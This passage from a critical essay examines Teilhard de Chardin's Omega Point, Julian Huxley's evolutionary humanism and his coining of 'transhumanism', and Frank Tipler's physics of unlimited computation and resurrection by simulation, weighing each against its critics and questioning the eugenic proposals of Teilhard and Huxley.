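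7. *The lines meet in Omega.* If evolution is a rise of consciousness, it should culminate in a supreme consciousness. Teilhard calls this the Omega Point, a name that the physicist Frank Tipler later reused for something quite different.

Teilhard's claim about direction depends mainly on the fourth step, where he comes close to assuming what he wants to prove. He starts from the hypothesis that evolution is essentially the growth of radial energy. He then searches the countless changes in the fossil record for one that goes with consciousness, settles on the nervous system, and takes the order he finds as proof "that evolution has a direction". He saw the danger and insists that he is not reasoning in a vicious circle. Brains did grow in many animal lineages, but the fossil record doesn't establish that brains are the right thing to measure. Plants, which have no nerves, "do not count"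 in his survey. Vernadsky had the same problem when he inferred a direction for all living matter from the history of animal brains.

### What Omega has to be

Teilhard gives Omega four attributes: autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. He derives them from Omega's two functions, which are to make people love one another and to preserve what evolution has achieved.

Teilhard turned to love because he saw that crowding people together does not unite them. When he wrote, the most determined attempts to organise mankind were Communism and National Socialism, and they had produced "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". In his view, only love can unite people without crushing them, because it joins them "by what is deepest in themselves". But he thought nobody could love an anonymous collective or a being that will exist only in a million years, so Omega must be *actual*, a someone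 who already exists and attracts us.

Teilhard derived Omega's other attributes from the need for preservation. A civilisation that rests entirely on the Earth will vanish with it, and he thought this was the basic defect in every secular belief in progress. Omega must therefore be *autonomous*, with a centre of its own that does not depend on the forces driving evolution, since those forces will one day fail. It must be *irreversible*, so that what it has gathered can never come apart again. To meet these requirements, it must also be *transcendent*. Omega is the last term in the series that runs from atoms to minds, but it also stands outside the series, beyond time and space.

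Teilhard argued that Omega must also preserve individual persons. He rejected the Marxist view that it is enough for us to leave behind works, discoveries and an example, which he considered only a shadow of us. He thought the most valuable thing a human life produces is a unique centre from which the universe is seen, and that we cannot pass this centre on like a torch because "we are the very flame of that torch". Consciousness can therefore survive in the universe only if conscious persons do. For the same reason, he rejected the kind of pantheism in which the self dissolves like a grain of salt in the sea. He held that union differentiates, as when cells in a body take on distinct roles, or when lovers possess themselves most fully as they say they are lost in each other.

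Teilhard could thus give the dead, whom Fedorov wanted to resurrect, a place in the future that most believers in progress deny them. In Teilhard's account, an animal's radial energy sinks back into ordinary energy when it dies, but a human being's escapes and turns toward Omega. No human generation is therefore merely a means to later ones, though animal generations still are, and he offers little consolation for that.

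Teilhard's rule that union differentiates does not support all the conclusions he draws from it. A liver cell is more specialised than a free-living cell but not more independent, and an ant-hill, his own example of bad union, also gives its members distinct roles. Good friendships and marriages do make people more themselves, but this happens while everyone involved is alive and is not evidence of what happens after death. Teilhard's real reason for believing in survival is that the effort of evolution would otherwise be wasted, and he rules out the extinction of mankind for the same reason.

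### "Not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly"

Near the end of the book, Teilhard considers how humanity might die out early. A comet could strike the Earth, microbes could overwhelm us, or we could destroy ourselves by war or stop having children. He calls each of these "perfectly feasible" but says that we have "higher reasons for being sure that they *will not* happen".

Teilhard argues that life began on Earth only once and crossed the threshold of reflection only once. The palaeontologist William Diller Matthew had suggested that if humans died out, another thinking species would soon replace them, but Teilhard saw no branch of the tree of life from which one might grow. He concludes that the future of evolution depends on humanity. If humanity failed, the universe would have aborted its own work, "which we have already decided to be absurd". Humanity is therefore irreplaceable and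 must reach the goal, however improbable that may seem, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly".

The words "already decided" refer to a passage some forty pages earlier, where Teilhard argues that evolution has reached a dangerous stage because it has produced beings who can judge it. Animals keep going out of instinct, but humans can ask whether continuing is worth the effort, and he predicts "strikes in the noosphere" if they conclude that it is not. They will push evolution forward only if they believe that something of their work will last for ever. Teilhard allows no middle position between nature meeting this demand and thought being "still-born in a self-abortive and absurd universe".

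Teilhard admits at this point that neither side has tangible evidence, and that hope is supported only by "rational invitations to an act of faith". Yet on the next page he writes that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it appears "to us as vitally necessary". By the time he discusses the comet, he treats this act of faith as a settled result. He uses his refusal to believe in an absurd universe as a premise, without ever refuting the possibility.

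In his 1948 essay *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, Teilhard de Chardin argues that reflective beings cannot act wholeheartedly without the prospect of an irreversible and personal future. He concludes that the universe must have the properties that "the functional needs of reflective action" require, and he counts these properties as physical facts, comparable to the dimensions of space and time.

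The psychological half of this argument is doubtful. T. H. Huxley expected the Earth's upward course to reverse some day and still urged people to improve the conditions of life. People care for the dying and plant trees that will be dead in three hundred years. Some might lose heart if they thought about the end of the Sun, but it is far from clear that mankind as a whole would stop making an effort.

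Even if people would stop working without hope, it does not follow that they will be spared disasters such as a comet strike, because comets' orbits do not depend on human morale. Immanuel Kant had argued similarly that anyone who takes morality seriously has to assume God and immortality, but he called this a belief for the purposes of action and denied that it gives us knowledge of how things are. Teilhard could have defended a belief of that kind, but he went further and predicted that certain disasters would not occur.

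Teilhard's second argument is that, to produce us, the world has "juggled miraculously with too many improbabilities" for there to be any risk in trusting it to the end. But if many planets had started on the same course and nearly all had failed, the inhabitants of a surviving one would see the same run of luck in their past, so they could not infer from it that their luck would hold. Nor does his claim that we are irreplaceable guarantee our survival. It shows how much would be lost if humanity died out, which is a good reason to watch for comets and prevent wars, but it does not make comet strikes or wars less likely.

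The phrase "not necessarily but infallibly" has a clear meaning in the theology of Thomas Aquinas, which every Jesuit of Teilhard's generation studied. Aquinas held that what God intends comes about infallibly even when it comes about through free choices, so the phrase is less contradictory than it sounds. Without God, it is hard to say what would make the outcome certain.

Teilhard came close to admitting this in the postscript he added in 1948. He writes that the final success of mankind is not "necessary, inevitable and certain", because evolution depends on chance at the bottom and freedom at the top. In a footnote he adds that, for Christians, the God who became man does guarantee success, but that this goes beyond the limits he had set himself. The certainty in the main text thus comes from the theology he had promised to leave out. Moore had exempted arguments of this kind from his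 charge of fallacy, but they can reassure only readers who share the faith behind them.

In the postscript, Teilhard instead gives a statistical reason for confidence. He says that in a population as large as mankind's, chance successes become more likely and errors of freedom less likely. This is sound if people try different things independently, because their mistakes then tend to cancel out. But he also hopes and expects that mankind will become ever more closely united. A fully united mankind would make its largest decisions only once, so there would be no independent attempts to offset a mistake.

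### Refusal, suffering and eugenics

Teilhard did not think that everyone would accept Omega. He describes two possible endings. In the first, which he says we should work for, science conquers disease and hunger, hatred fades, and the final convergence takes place in peace. In the second, evil grows alongside good until the noosphere splits into two camps, "each attracted to an opposite pole of adoration". Love then completes only the part of mankind that has agreed to go beyond itself. He notes that this second ending is closer to the traditional Christian picture of the last days.

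So "infallibly" can mean only that some part of humanity will arrive. Teilhard does not say how large a part, or what becomes of the rest. Fedorov, who wanted nobody left out, could not have accepted the second ending. That ending is also hard to reconcile with the argument against catastrophe, which holds that the universe would be absurd if it lost mankind but leaves unclear how much of mankind could be lost before this became true.

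Critics complained of the book's optimism, and Teilhard replied in an appendix on evil. He says that a universe that advances by trial and error is bound to produce many failures for each success, and that one individual makes room for another by dying. He calls suffering and failure "by-products" of the noosphere's development, and says that human history resembles "a way of the Cross". This explains why such a universe contains so much suffering, but it does not show that the result justifies the suffering. In his view human victims survive in Omega, but he offers no comparable answer for the animals that suffered during the hundreds of millions of years before any creature could reflect.

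His view of evolution also led him to practical advice, most of it mild. He wanted more money for research than for armaments, closer cooperation between nations and a reconciliation of science with religion. He also wrote that we have let our race "develop at random" and have thought too little about what should replace natural selection once medicine has suspended it. He considered it indispensable to develop "a nobly human form of eugenics" in the coming centuries. He then moved directly from individuals to eugenics "applied to society", under which he listed the distribution of resources and "the physiology of nations and races".

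When he wrote this, Germany was sterilising people under a eugenic law, and several American states and Scandinavian countries had such laws too. Teilhard did not support Nazi doctrine, and earlier in the book he attacks the belief that one race should dominate the others. He says that any eugenics must meet a standard worthy of human personality, but not who would apply the standard or whether anyone could refuse. He was similarly vague about politics. He calls modern totalitarianism monstrous and then asks whether it is not "the distortion of something magnificent, and thus quite near to the truth". Someone sure of history's direction can easily see a crime as a good tendency gone wrong. Teilhard's respect for persons restrained him, but it did not give him a rule about what may be done to them.

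### Critics and defenders

*The Phenomenon of Man* sold very well. In a 1961 review with the same title, the British biologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on the immune system, called most of the book nonsense and wrote that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had first deceived himself.

Medawar's main complaint is that Teilhard uses words from physics as metaphors and then reasons as if they had kept their scientific meaning. Physicists can define and measure energy, tension, force and dimension, but Teilhard describes consciousness sometimes as a form of energy and sometimes as a dimension or something made of particles. Teilhard also says that complexity increases "in geometrical progression" from the simplest animals upward, though he has no scale for measuring complexity. This criticism is fair, and it most weakens the theory of the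 two energies. Nobody can measure radial energy, and Teilhard's only way to tell how much of it a thing has is to look at how complex or conscious the thing is, so radial energy cannot explain why things become complex and conscious.

Medawar also denies that evolution has a main track or "privileged axis". He jokes that on Teilhard's account the nervous system becomes more complex in every line of evolution, "except only in those in which it does not occur". This is accurate, since Teilhard sets aside plants and treats insects as a dead end. A defender can correctly reply that Teilhard needed only one line to reach reflection, but that doesn't prove the rest of life was directed toward it.

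Medawar accuses both Teilhard and Julian Huxley of believing that evolution foils the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, cannot decrease if the system exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Living things can become more ordered without breaking this law because the Earth receives energy from the Sun and gives off heat. The accusation partly misses Teilhard's position, since he accepts that tangential energy runs down as physicists say and exempts only radial energy, which no physicist has ever observed. He is more open to criticism on the conservation of energy, because he admits that on his theory the total energy of the universe constantly increases. He defends this by saying that the increase becomes noticeable only in highly conscious beings such as humans, but he does not suggest how anyone might look for it.

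The rest of the review is less useful. Medawar attributes the book's success to readers who "have been educated far beyond their capacity to undertake analytical thought", which insults them without addressing the book's argument. He also quotes the sentence about vital necessity in a mocking list at the start but never returns to it, although Teilhard's confidence about the future depends on that claim.

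The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who too rejected the prevailing genetic theory of evolution, admired the book's vision but thought it left the problems as unsolved as before. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* reprints long extracts from his review. Polanyi was puzzled that Huxley, who held that natural selection is the only basic mechanism of evolution, could praise a writer who believed in an active striving toward higher consciousness. He explained the praise by arguing that Teilhard had written an epic poem, a new Book of Genesis with scientific facts as its imagery, and was so vague about heredity that people with opposite views could enjoy it equally.

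George Gaylord Simpson, a leading twentieth-century palaeontologist, considered the book primarily religious and not scientific, according to the Theological Studies article. The best evidence for his judgement is in the book's epilogue, *The Christian Phenomenon*, where Teilhard de Chardin (1955) says that he would never have ventured to form the hypothesis of Omega if he had not already found its model in his Christian faith. He also offers Christianity as the "cross-check" that confirms Omega's existence. But because he took the model from Christianity, its agreement with Christianity doesn't confirm that Omega exists.

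Defenders have had most success with particular parts of the theory. The article in Theological Studies defends the "within" of matter as a conclusion reached by normal palaeontological reasoning. A palaeontologist who finds a well-developed animal in one layer of rock assumes that it had ancestors in a lower one. But palaeontologists have found many such ancestors where they expected them, whereas nobody has ever found a trace of consciousness in an atom. Some philosophers today still argue that mind could not have arisen from wholly mindless matter, but new properties can come from new arrangements, as when molecules that are not themselves wet make up water.

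The same article defends Teilhard's use of "orthogenesis", by then a disreputable word. It interprets the word to mean only that each change in a lineage limits the changes that can follow, which most biologists would accept. Some passages support this reading, but others are much closer to the inner drive that biologists had abandoned. He suggests, for example, that the tiger has long fangs because it has inherited "the soul of a carnivore". By 1948 he had grown more cautious. In *The Human Rebound* he grants that the Darwinians are "possibly and indeed probably" right about life before man, and he confines purpose to human beings, who do plan and invent. This is the most defensible version of his view, but if selection without foresight produced everything before us, there was no drive toward consciousness that we can count on to carry us further.

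Medawar himself suggested a way to rescue the law of complexity-consciousness. He says that a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, so radial energy might be understood as information. Some of Teilhard's admirers have since developed this idea. It fits one of Teilhard's own comparisons, that the same calories can feed very different thoughts, just as the same letters can make nonsense or a beautiful poem. It also removes the conflict with physics, because information can build up in one place while energy runs down overall.

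Translating radial energy into information creates problems. In the engineers' sense, information measures how many different messages might have been sent, so a random string of letters contains more of it than a poem of the same length. Information is also not a force, so it cannot draw matter "forwards" as radial energy was supposed to do. Nor does it bring consciousness with it. Medawar called the step from information to consciousness a "silly little metaphysical conceit", though serious scientists have since tried to take it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 that a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, meaning that the whole does something its separate parts do not. Other researchers dispute his theory. Even if it is right, it supports Teilhard only in part, because it implies that a hugely complicated machine in which signals pass in only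 one direction would have no consciousness, so complexity alone would not be enough.

### The Church's judgement

In June 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, issued a *monitum*, or formal warning, about Teilhard's works. It did not judge the science, but said the works contained "ambiguities and indeed even serious errors" that offended Catholic doctrine. It asked bishops, heads of religious orders and rectors of seminaries to protect people's minds, especially those of the young. The Holy Office did not list the errors, but *The Phenomenon of Man* gives some idea of what worried it. In the book, Teilhard makes Christ the leader of evolution, treats evil as a statistical by-product of growth, and leaves open whether some "primordial deviation", such as the Fall, is needed to explain it.

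Popes have since spoken of him more warmly. In 1966 Paul VI told workers at a pharmaceutical plant that Teilhard, among many fancies and inaccuracies, had found an intelligent principle within things. In 1981, the centenary of Teilhard's birth, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli praised him in a letter written on behalf of John Paul II, but the Vatican press office then explained that the letter did not revise the warning. Benedict XVI spoke in 2009 of Teilhard's "great vision" of a cosmos that becomes a living offering to God. Francis cited him in a note to his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), where he wrote that all creatures are moving forward with us toward God, a view more generous to animals than Teilhard's. In Mongolia in 2023, Francis called Teilhard a priest who had often been misunderstood.

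These remarks endorse a religious vision in which creation is fulfilled in Christ, but not radial energy or the claim that humanity cannot die out early. A Catholic can accept the vision without accepting either of those ideas.

Teilhard's name came up again in 2026 in a response to Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo attended its presentation on 25 May, according to a photograph caption in McLellan (2026), *Pope Leo joins tech, political leaders on Vanity Fair list*. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, the theologian and religious sister Ilia Delio (2026) objects to the encyclical's answer to what it means to be human. She sums up that answer as "remain" and finds it "too small" for the Catholic tradition and for the moment. Teilhard would probably have sympathised,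 since he believed that mankind was unfinished and had to go beyond itself. But he also held that nothing counts as an advance unless the persons who took part in it survive as themselves. A future that simply replaced them would have failed by his standard, however intelligent its inhabitants were.

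## Julian Huxley's evolutionary humanism and the word "transhumanism"

The English biologist Julian Huxley (1887–1975) agreed with Teilhard that evolution had been raising the level of life for hundreds of millions of years and that humanity now had to carry it further. But he did not believe in God, and he was a leading Darwinian. His *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942) combined natural selection with genetics and gave the combined theory its name. In 1946 he became the first director-general of UNESCO. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) shows that he spent much of his life trying to build a new religion on evolutionary biology. He called it scientific humanism, then evolutionary humanism, and in the 1950s also transhumanism.

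### A criterion of progress

In the last chapter of the 1942 book, Huxley distinguished progress from specialisation. A lineage specialises when it becomes better at one way of life, as horses became better at running and grazing. It progresses when it becomes better at living in general, which Huxley judged by greater control over the environment and greater independence of it. A mammal, for example, is more independent than a lizard because it can keep its body warm without the sun.

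In *A Re-definition of Progress*, an essay he reprinted in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), Huxley says that we have no right to see a cosmic purpose or a divine intention in this trend. He also admits that most lineages make no progress or even go backwards. His claim about progress concerns only the highest level that any living thing has reached, so the microbes and plants that never evolved a brain do not count against it, though they do count against Vernadsky's claim about living matter as a whole.

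Julian's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, stated the same criterion in *Reflections on Progress* (1947) and added that single-celled organisms, which depend almost totally on their surroundings, may well outlive their more progressive rivals. This shows that the criterion measures something other than success in natural selection, but it doesn't refute Julian, who never said that progress was the surest way to survive. Other biologists chose different criteria. Theodosius Dobzhansky, another founder of the modern synthesis, preferred adaptability.

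### Why only humans could go further

Huxley thought that nearly every other lineage had reached a dead end. Specialised animals can flourish for a very long time, but only within narrow limits, as birds have done for some twenty million years. Insects are held back by breathing through air tubes, which keep them small and leave little room for a brain. Ants, the most advanced insects, have made no progress for nearly fifty million years. Apes could not produce a second human species because the first would compete with it. In 1950 he could name only one large-scale advance in the previous ten million years, the evolution of man. He had written in 1942 that progress "hangs on but a single thread", the human germ-plasm, or hereditary material.

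Humans escaped these limits because speech and conceptual thought let them pass on what they have learned. Traditions can change much faster than genes. Huxley estimated that a major cultural change took about a million years in the early Old Stone Age, a century in historic times, and a decade or less in his own day. Traditions can also borrow from one another and merge, which species can hardly ever do, so a culture that has become too specialised can still recover.

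This explains well why humans have changed so fast, but it is weaker as proof that nothing else ever could. Huxley notes that the reptiles from which mammals descend were a small and insignificant line for perhaps fifty million years. A biologist at the time would have had little reason to pick them out. And if humans died out, apes would no longer face human competition. Huxley nevertheless thought that a virus that exterminated humanity would almost certainly end all hope of major progress on Earth. He did allow that such a virus might come, which Teilhard had ruled out.

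### The 1943 lecture and Broad's objection

In 1893, T. H. Huxley told an Oxford audience that moral progress means combating the cosmic process. His grandson Julian answered him in the same lecture series on 11 June 1943. In *Evolutionary ethics*, Huxley (1943) argued that the conflict disappears once we stop equating evolution with natural selection. In his account, evolution has had three phases. Lifeless matter changes by physical interaction, living things change by natural selection, and human societies change mainly because people choose between ideas and values. Morality belongs to this last phase, so someone who restrains an aggressive impulse is continuing evolution by a newer method rather than fighting it. Huxley later called it a "glorious paradox" that a purposeless mechanism had finally generated purpose in our own species.

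He then drew moral principles from the trend. He held that it is right to realise new possibilities, especially those that people value for their own sake, to respect individuals and help them develop, and to build a society in which all this can happen. The two Huxleys were closer in practice than their slogans suggest. As Dunér points out, Julian did not mean natural selection when he spoke of ensuring evolution, and both men wanted people to replace the struggle for existence with something kinder. They disagreed about whether the history of life gives anyone a reason to do so.

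The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture at length in the journal *Mind* (Broad 1944, *Critical Notices*). He agreed with Moore that evolution can teach us about means but not about which ends are good in themselves. Evolution has taken many directions, including the one that leads to tapeworms, so Huxley needed a standard of value before he could call one of them the most desirable.

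Huxley took up this kind of objection in *A Re-definition of Progress*. Some people, he wrote, think it "mere question-begging" to call any trend better than another. He replied that "we can judge by results." In his view, Goethe's *Faust* and Beethoven's Fifth Symphony have a higher value than anything savage man created, and a world with antelopes, song-birds and butterflies is better than one with only worms, polyps and protozoa.

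Most readers will agree about the butterflies because they already value beauty and variety, and they would still do so if worms had come last. Huxley therefore grants Broad's point in his reply. He defends the value claim by appealing to our judgement of the results, which is a good defence but doesn't rely on evolution as a moral authority. He also changes his measure of progress from stage to stage. He uses complexity for atoms and molecules, and control and independence for animals. For the higher animals he adds knowledge and feeling, and for humans the attainment of intrinsic values. Progress at that last stage is desirable by definition, because value is part of what he is measuring.

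Judging by results also means counting the bad ones. In the preface to the same book, Huxley lists Nazi extermination camps and Communist purges among the discoveries of his lifetime. He concedes that every rise makes a deeper fall possible, but says this does not cast doubt on the trend, because the highest level still goes up. That is a fair defence of the claim that evolution has a direction. But whether a world with both better music and worse crimes is a better world depends on all the good and evil in it, not just its highest achievements.

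When Huxley later called the lecture's attempt to relate morality to evolution "inadequate" but still a step in the right direction, he had not given up the project.

### The essay of 1957

Huxley's *Transhumanism*, the five-page essay that opens *New Bottles for New Wine*, begins with the claim that after a thousand million years of evolution the universe is becoming conscious of itself. Huxley adds that this is happening in one tiny fragment of the universe, "in a few of us human beings". Literally, then, the claim is that some people now know roughly how the universe developed, which is true and remarkable. Saying that the universe has become conscious adds a conscious being that does not exist. When a lighthouse keeper studies the coast, we don't say that the coast has begun to see itself, although the keeper lives on it. The phrase makes human knowledge look like something the universe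 had been missing.

Huxley next compares man to someone suddenly appointed managing director of "the business of evolution" "without being asked if he wanted it". He adds that man cannot refuse the job, because he determines the future direction of evolution on Earth whether or not he is conscious of it. Huxley is right that people influence evolution, since clearing forests, breeding animals and curing diseases all affect which living things leave descendants. Even deciding to leave a forest alone has such effects. If people are responsible for what they knowingly cause, they cannot escape responsibility for these effects.

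Unlike the managing director to whom Huxley compares it, humanity has no employer to tell it what to aim at. Huxley says that its job is to realise the world's "inherent potentialities as fully as possible", but cruelty is one of those potentialities, and many others exclude one another, since the same land cannot be both a forest and a city. He therefore has to choose among them, and he chooses the well-developed, well-integrated human personality, which he calls the highest product of evolution.

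That choice makes his programme humane and surprisingly modest. He wants beautiful towns, better education, slower population growth, and techniques for achieving spiritual peace that people could learn as they learn tennis. He says our "cosmic duty" is to enjoy and use our own capacities and to serve the community and future generations. He does not mention thinking machines or immortality. He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

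The essay ends with a bolder prophecy that once enough people can say "I believe in transhumanism", humanity will be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man. Peking man belonged to an earlier species with a smaller brain, so it is hard to see how man could change that much and remain man. Huxley may have been thinking more of ways of life than of bodies. He also writes that the species can transcend itself "if it wishes", after calling its destiny inescapable. The two statements are compatible, because we cannot avoid influencing evolution but may do it well or badly. But the word "destiny" blurs the difference between the influence we cannot avoid and the aim Huxley recommends, which makes the aim look predetermined.

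### Who used the word first

Dunér traces Huxley's invention of the word "transhumanism" to a private note of 11 February 1951. Huxley had come across "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and asked himself, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He liked the prefix because it suggested transformation and looked ahead, whereas "evolutionary" pointed back to the biological past. He first used the word in public that April, in a lecture in Washington. Many writers say he coined it in his 1927 book *Religion Without Revelation*, but it does not appear there. The mistake probably arose because he published a revised edition of the book in 1957, the same year as his essay on transhumanism.

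Others had used the word "transhumanism" before Huxley. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (Dard and Moatti, 2016) traces it to the French engineer Jean Coutrot, who planned a "Précis de Transhumanisme" for a conference at Pontigny in May 1939. Coutrot gave it several meanings, among them a humanism that would develop as the sciences of man advanced. In 1940 the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of transhumanism in St Paul, meaning the human capacity to go beyond our condition and meet God. This sense is close to that of Dante's verb *trasumanar*, which describes his ascent toward heaven. Teilhard used the adjective "trans-human" from the late 1930s, and in 1949 he wrote of everyone's freedom to "trans-humanise" himself.

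Huxley may have picked the word up from any of these. Coutrot was a friend of Aldous, who could have passed it on to Julian, but Dard and Moatti doubt that the question can be settled. The historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak think Huxley probably read Lighthall's article, though Dunér notes that they offer no precise evidence and that Huxley and Lighthall never met or corresponded. Several people could easily have coined the word independently, since its parts were familiar. Huxley held the idea before the word appeared. He was drawing graphs of accelerating evolutionary progress in 1917, and by 1923 he was writing that evolution could become conscious through the human mind.

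### Where Huxley parted from Teilhard

Huxley met Teilhard in Paris in 1946 and felt that they had been separately pursuing similar ideas since their twenties. Teilhard liked Huxley's phrase about evolution becoming conscious of itself and always credited him when he used it. Huxley adopted the words "noosphere" and "psychosocial" from Teilhard.

Huxley, a biologist who did not believe in God, accepts much of Teilhard de Chardin's metaphysics in his introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. He agrees that the universe is a single process, that humanity marks a critical point in it, and that human beings are converging. He observes that other successful animals split into many species, but migration and intermarriage kept humans as one, and better communications are now joining their cultures into one "interthinking group". He also accepts that something like mind must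 be present in all matter, though only as a potential.

Huxley was less sure than Teilhard that growing complexity causes mind, and suggested that it might only be a precondition. He admitted that Omega puzzled him. Teilhard presumably thought of it as a final state, but Huxley preferred to see it as a new form of organisation beyond which we cannot yet imagine anything. He feared that Teilhard was turning impersonal parts of reality into a person, and could not follow him "all the way" in reconciling the supernatural elements of Christianity with evolution. Huxley was blunter in his first essay on transhumanism, in 1951, where he called God an erroneous hypothesis, and the next year he turned down an article by Teilhard as not scientific enough. Teilhard told friends that Huxley had a "rather boyish human faith".

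Without Omega, Huxley could not promise that humanity would succeed, or that anything of the dead would survive. He offered people a part in a great process, which he hoped would stop them from feeling insulted by death or by their own insignificance. Teilhard had already considered this kind of comfort and thought it left only a shadow of the person. Some secular readers, however, felt that Huxley had kept too much religion, and one commentator on *New Bottles for New Wine* joked, "There is no God and Sir Julian Huxley is His prophet".

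### Eugenics

Huxley wanted his new religion partly so that people would accept eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by influencing who has children. In a 1936 lecture he complained that most people rejected artificial insemination and similar methods out of a vague feeling that they were unnatural. He thought that only an equally strong attitude, one "we may still call religious", could overcome this feeling, and he expected eugenics to become part of the religion of the future.

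Eugenics also fitted his theory of progress. If progress depends on human heredity, and natural selection no longer improves it, people have to consider improving it themselves. In *A Re-definition of Progress*, Huxley compares eugenics to the artificial selection of domestic animals and plants, and says that it would work faster and less wastefully than natural selection. He also warns that progress could stop if the wrong pattern of births lowered the average level of inborn intelligence and moral character too far. He rejected Nazi racial doctrine, which he called a myth, but not the idea that some people's heredity is better than others'.

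Yet his own account of human evolution gives little support to this programme. He says that our inherited mental powers have not changed appreciably since the cave-dwellers of the last Ice Age. If so, everything from farming to modern physics came from culture, and culture may be able to take us much further without any control over births. The comparison with farm animals is also poor. Breeders select cattle for their own purposes and without the animals' consent, whereas Huxley's ethics required respect for every individual's development, which surely includes the choice to have a family.

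In November 1942 Aldous warned his brother of a more general danger, that a religion occupied with a better future can easily make people ruthless, because they will do terrible things to reach a distant goal. T. H. Huxley had raised a practical objection to eugenics. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could pick out, from a hundred children under fourteen, those who would become useful members of society. The objection appears in the *Prolegomena*, the introduction to his lecture, which Julian reprinted beside his own reply in Huxley and Huxley (1947), *Evolution and ethics*.

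## Tipler's final computation and Kurzweil's six epochs

Julian Huxley could not assure his readers that mind would last. In 1986 the cosmologist John Barrow and the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler proposed a principle under which it would. Their book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* starts from the observation that we can only find ourselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. It then builds up to the Final Anthropic Principle, which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner mocked this as the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP. The initial observation follows from the fact that we exist, but that fact does little to support a claim about the whole of the future.

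Tipler has spent much of his career since then trying to turn the principle into physics. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has tried to reach a similar conclusion by extrapolating the growth curves of technology. Both men treat mind as computation, so they can replace Teilhard's unmeasurable radial energy with quantities that engineers can count.

### Unlimited thought in a finite time

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, defines a living being as anything that encodes information preserved by natural selection. He defines a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, which means people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. Tipler does not think this makes love or worship any less real, but he argues that they depend on information processing much as they depend on food, so physical limits on information processing are also limits on life. In his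 sense, life continues forever if it never stops processing information, the total it processes is infinite, and its memory can grow without limit. He added the last condition because a computer with a fixed memory would eventually start repeating itself.

Storing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature, T. (The 1989 article has "inversely proportional", but the rest of the calculation shows this is a slip.) If life has power P available, the number of bits it can process is at most proportional to the integral of P/T over time. Life can think forever only if that integral is infinite.

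In a universe that expands forever, the temperature falls and thinking takes less energy, so a finite store of energy might sustain thought forever. The physicist Freeman Dyson explored this possibility in 1979. But the living region would have to keep growing, and the expansion would weaken signals until its parts could no longer communicate. Tipler therefore turned to a closed universe, which is finite in size, stops expanding and then collapses. During the collapse, the temperature rises without limit, processing each bit takes more energy than the last, and only a finite time remains.

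Whether the integral can still be infinite depends on how fast the power grows. Let *s* be the time left before the end. If P/T grows in proportion to 1/*s*, it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Life can then process as many bits between one second and half a second before the end as between half a second and a quarter, and so on. There are infinitely many such intervals, so the total is infinite even though a clock would measure only one second. If P/T grows only as 1/√*s*, each interval adds less than the one before and the total is finite. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd found that the energy available for computing in a collapsing universe filled with radiation rises without limit, but too slowly for an infinite number of operations.

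Tipler needs a stronger source of power and finds it in uneven collapse. Most closed universes contract at different rates in different directions, and spend most of the time expanding along one axis while shrinking along the other two. This makes radiation hotter in some directions than in others, and a heat engine can run on the difference. Tipler calculates that this supplies enough energy to make the integral diverge. He measures the length of a life by its number of thoughts rather than by clock time, so by his measure beings in the last moments of such a universe would live for ever.

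They would also have to stay in contact. In most collapsing universes, event horizons form that signals cannot cross in the time left. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler proposes that life nudges the collapse so that light can travel around the universe first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. Life can do this only if it has spread everywhere. Every line of history then stays in contact with every other, and in the mathematics of the edge of spacetime they all end at a single point. Tipler named this the Omega Point, after Teilhard's. Because life near this point would fill the universe, control all its energy and hold unlimited information, he calls such life omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient.

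### Raising the dead by simulation

Light from everything that has ever happened would reach the Omega Point. Tipler infers that life near the end could in principle recover every detail of every human life and simulate each person completely. Simulated people would think, observe their surroundings and conclude that they exist, but could not discover that they were inside a computer. He sees no reason to call them less alive than we are. He expects future life to run these simulations because it must seek total knowledge to survive. The dead could live on instead of just repeating their old lives. A woman who died at eighty might wake in a twenty-year-old body with all her memories, among her ancestors and descendants. Tipler estimates that a brain can hold about a thousand years of experience, after which the Omega Point could enlarge her memory or guide her toward some kind of perfection.

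Fedorov wanted the living to work to resurrect the dead. In Tipler's version, the living can only wait, and the Omega Point decides whether the dead return and whether they go to heaven or hell.

Tipler acknowledges that it would be difficult to separate the traces of past lives from the background noise. In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe (2018) argues that even a successful simulation of a past life would not be a person. He argues that a digital simulation has no objective relation to the thing it simulates, and is only a physical process in the computer's components that somebody interprets as a city or a man. Someone who believes that a mind is the pattern of causes within a brain can reply that a machine might have the same pattern.

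Even then, it is doubtful that the simulated woman would be the one who died. Tipler says the Omega Point could run several simulations of the same person at once. Two such simulations would be two people, so they could not both be her, and an exact simulation is therefore not enough to bring a particular person back. The proposal also raises a moral problem, because Tipler says that examining a past life closely enough amounts to simulating it. If so, anyone who studied the victims of a massacre that closely would make them suffer it again.

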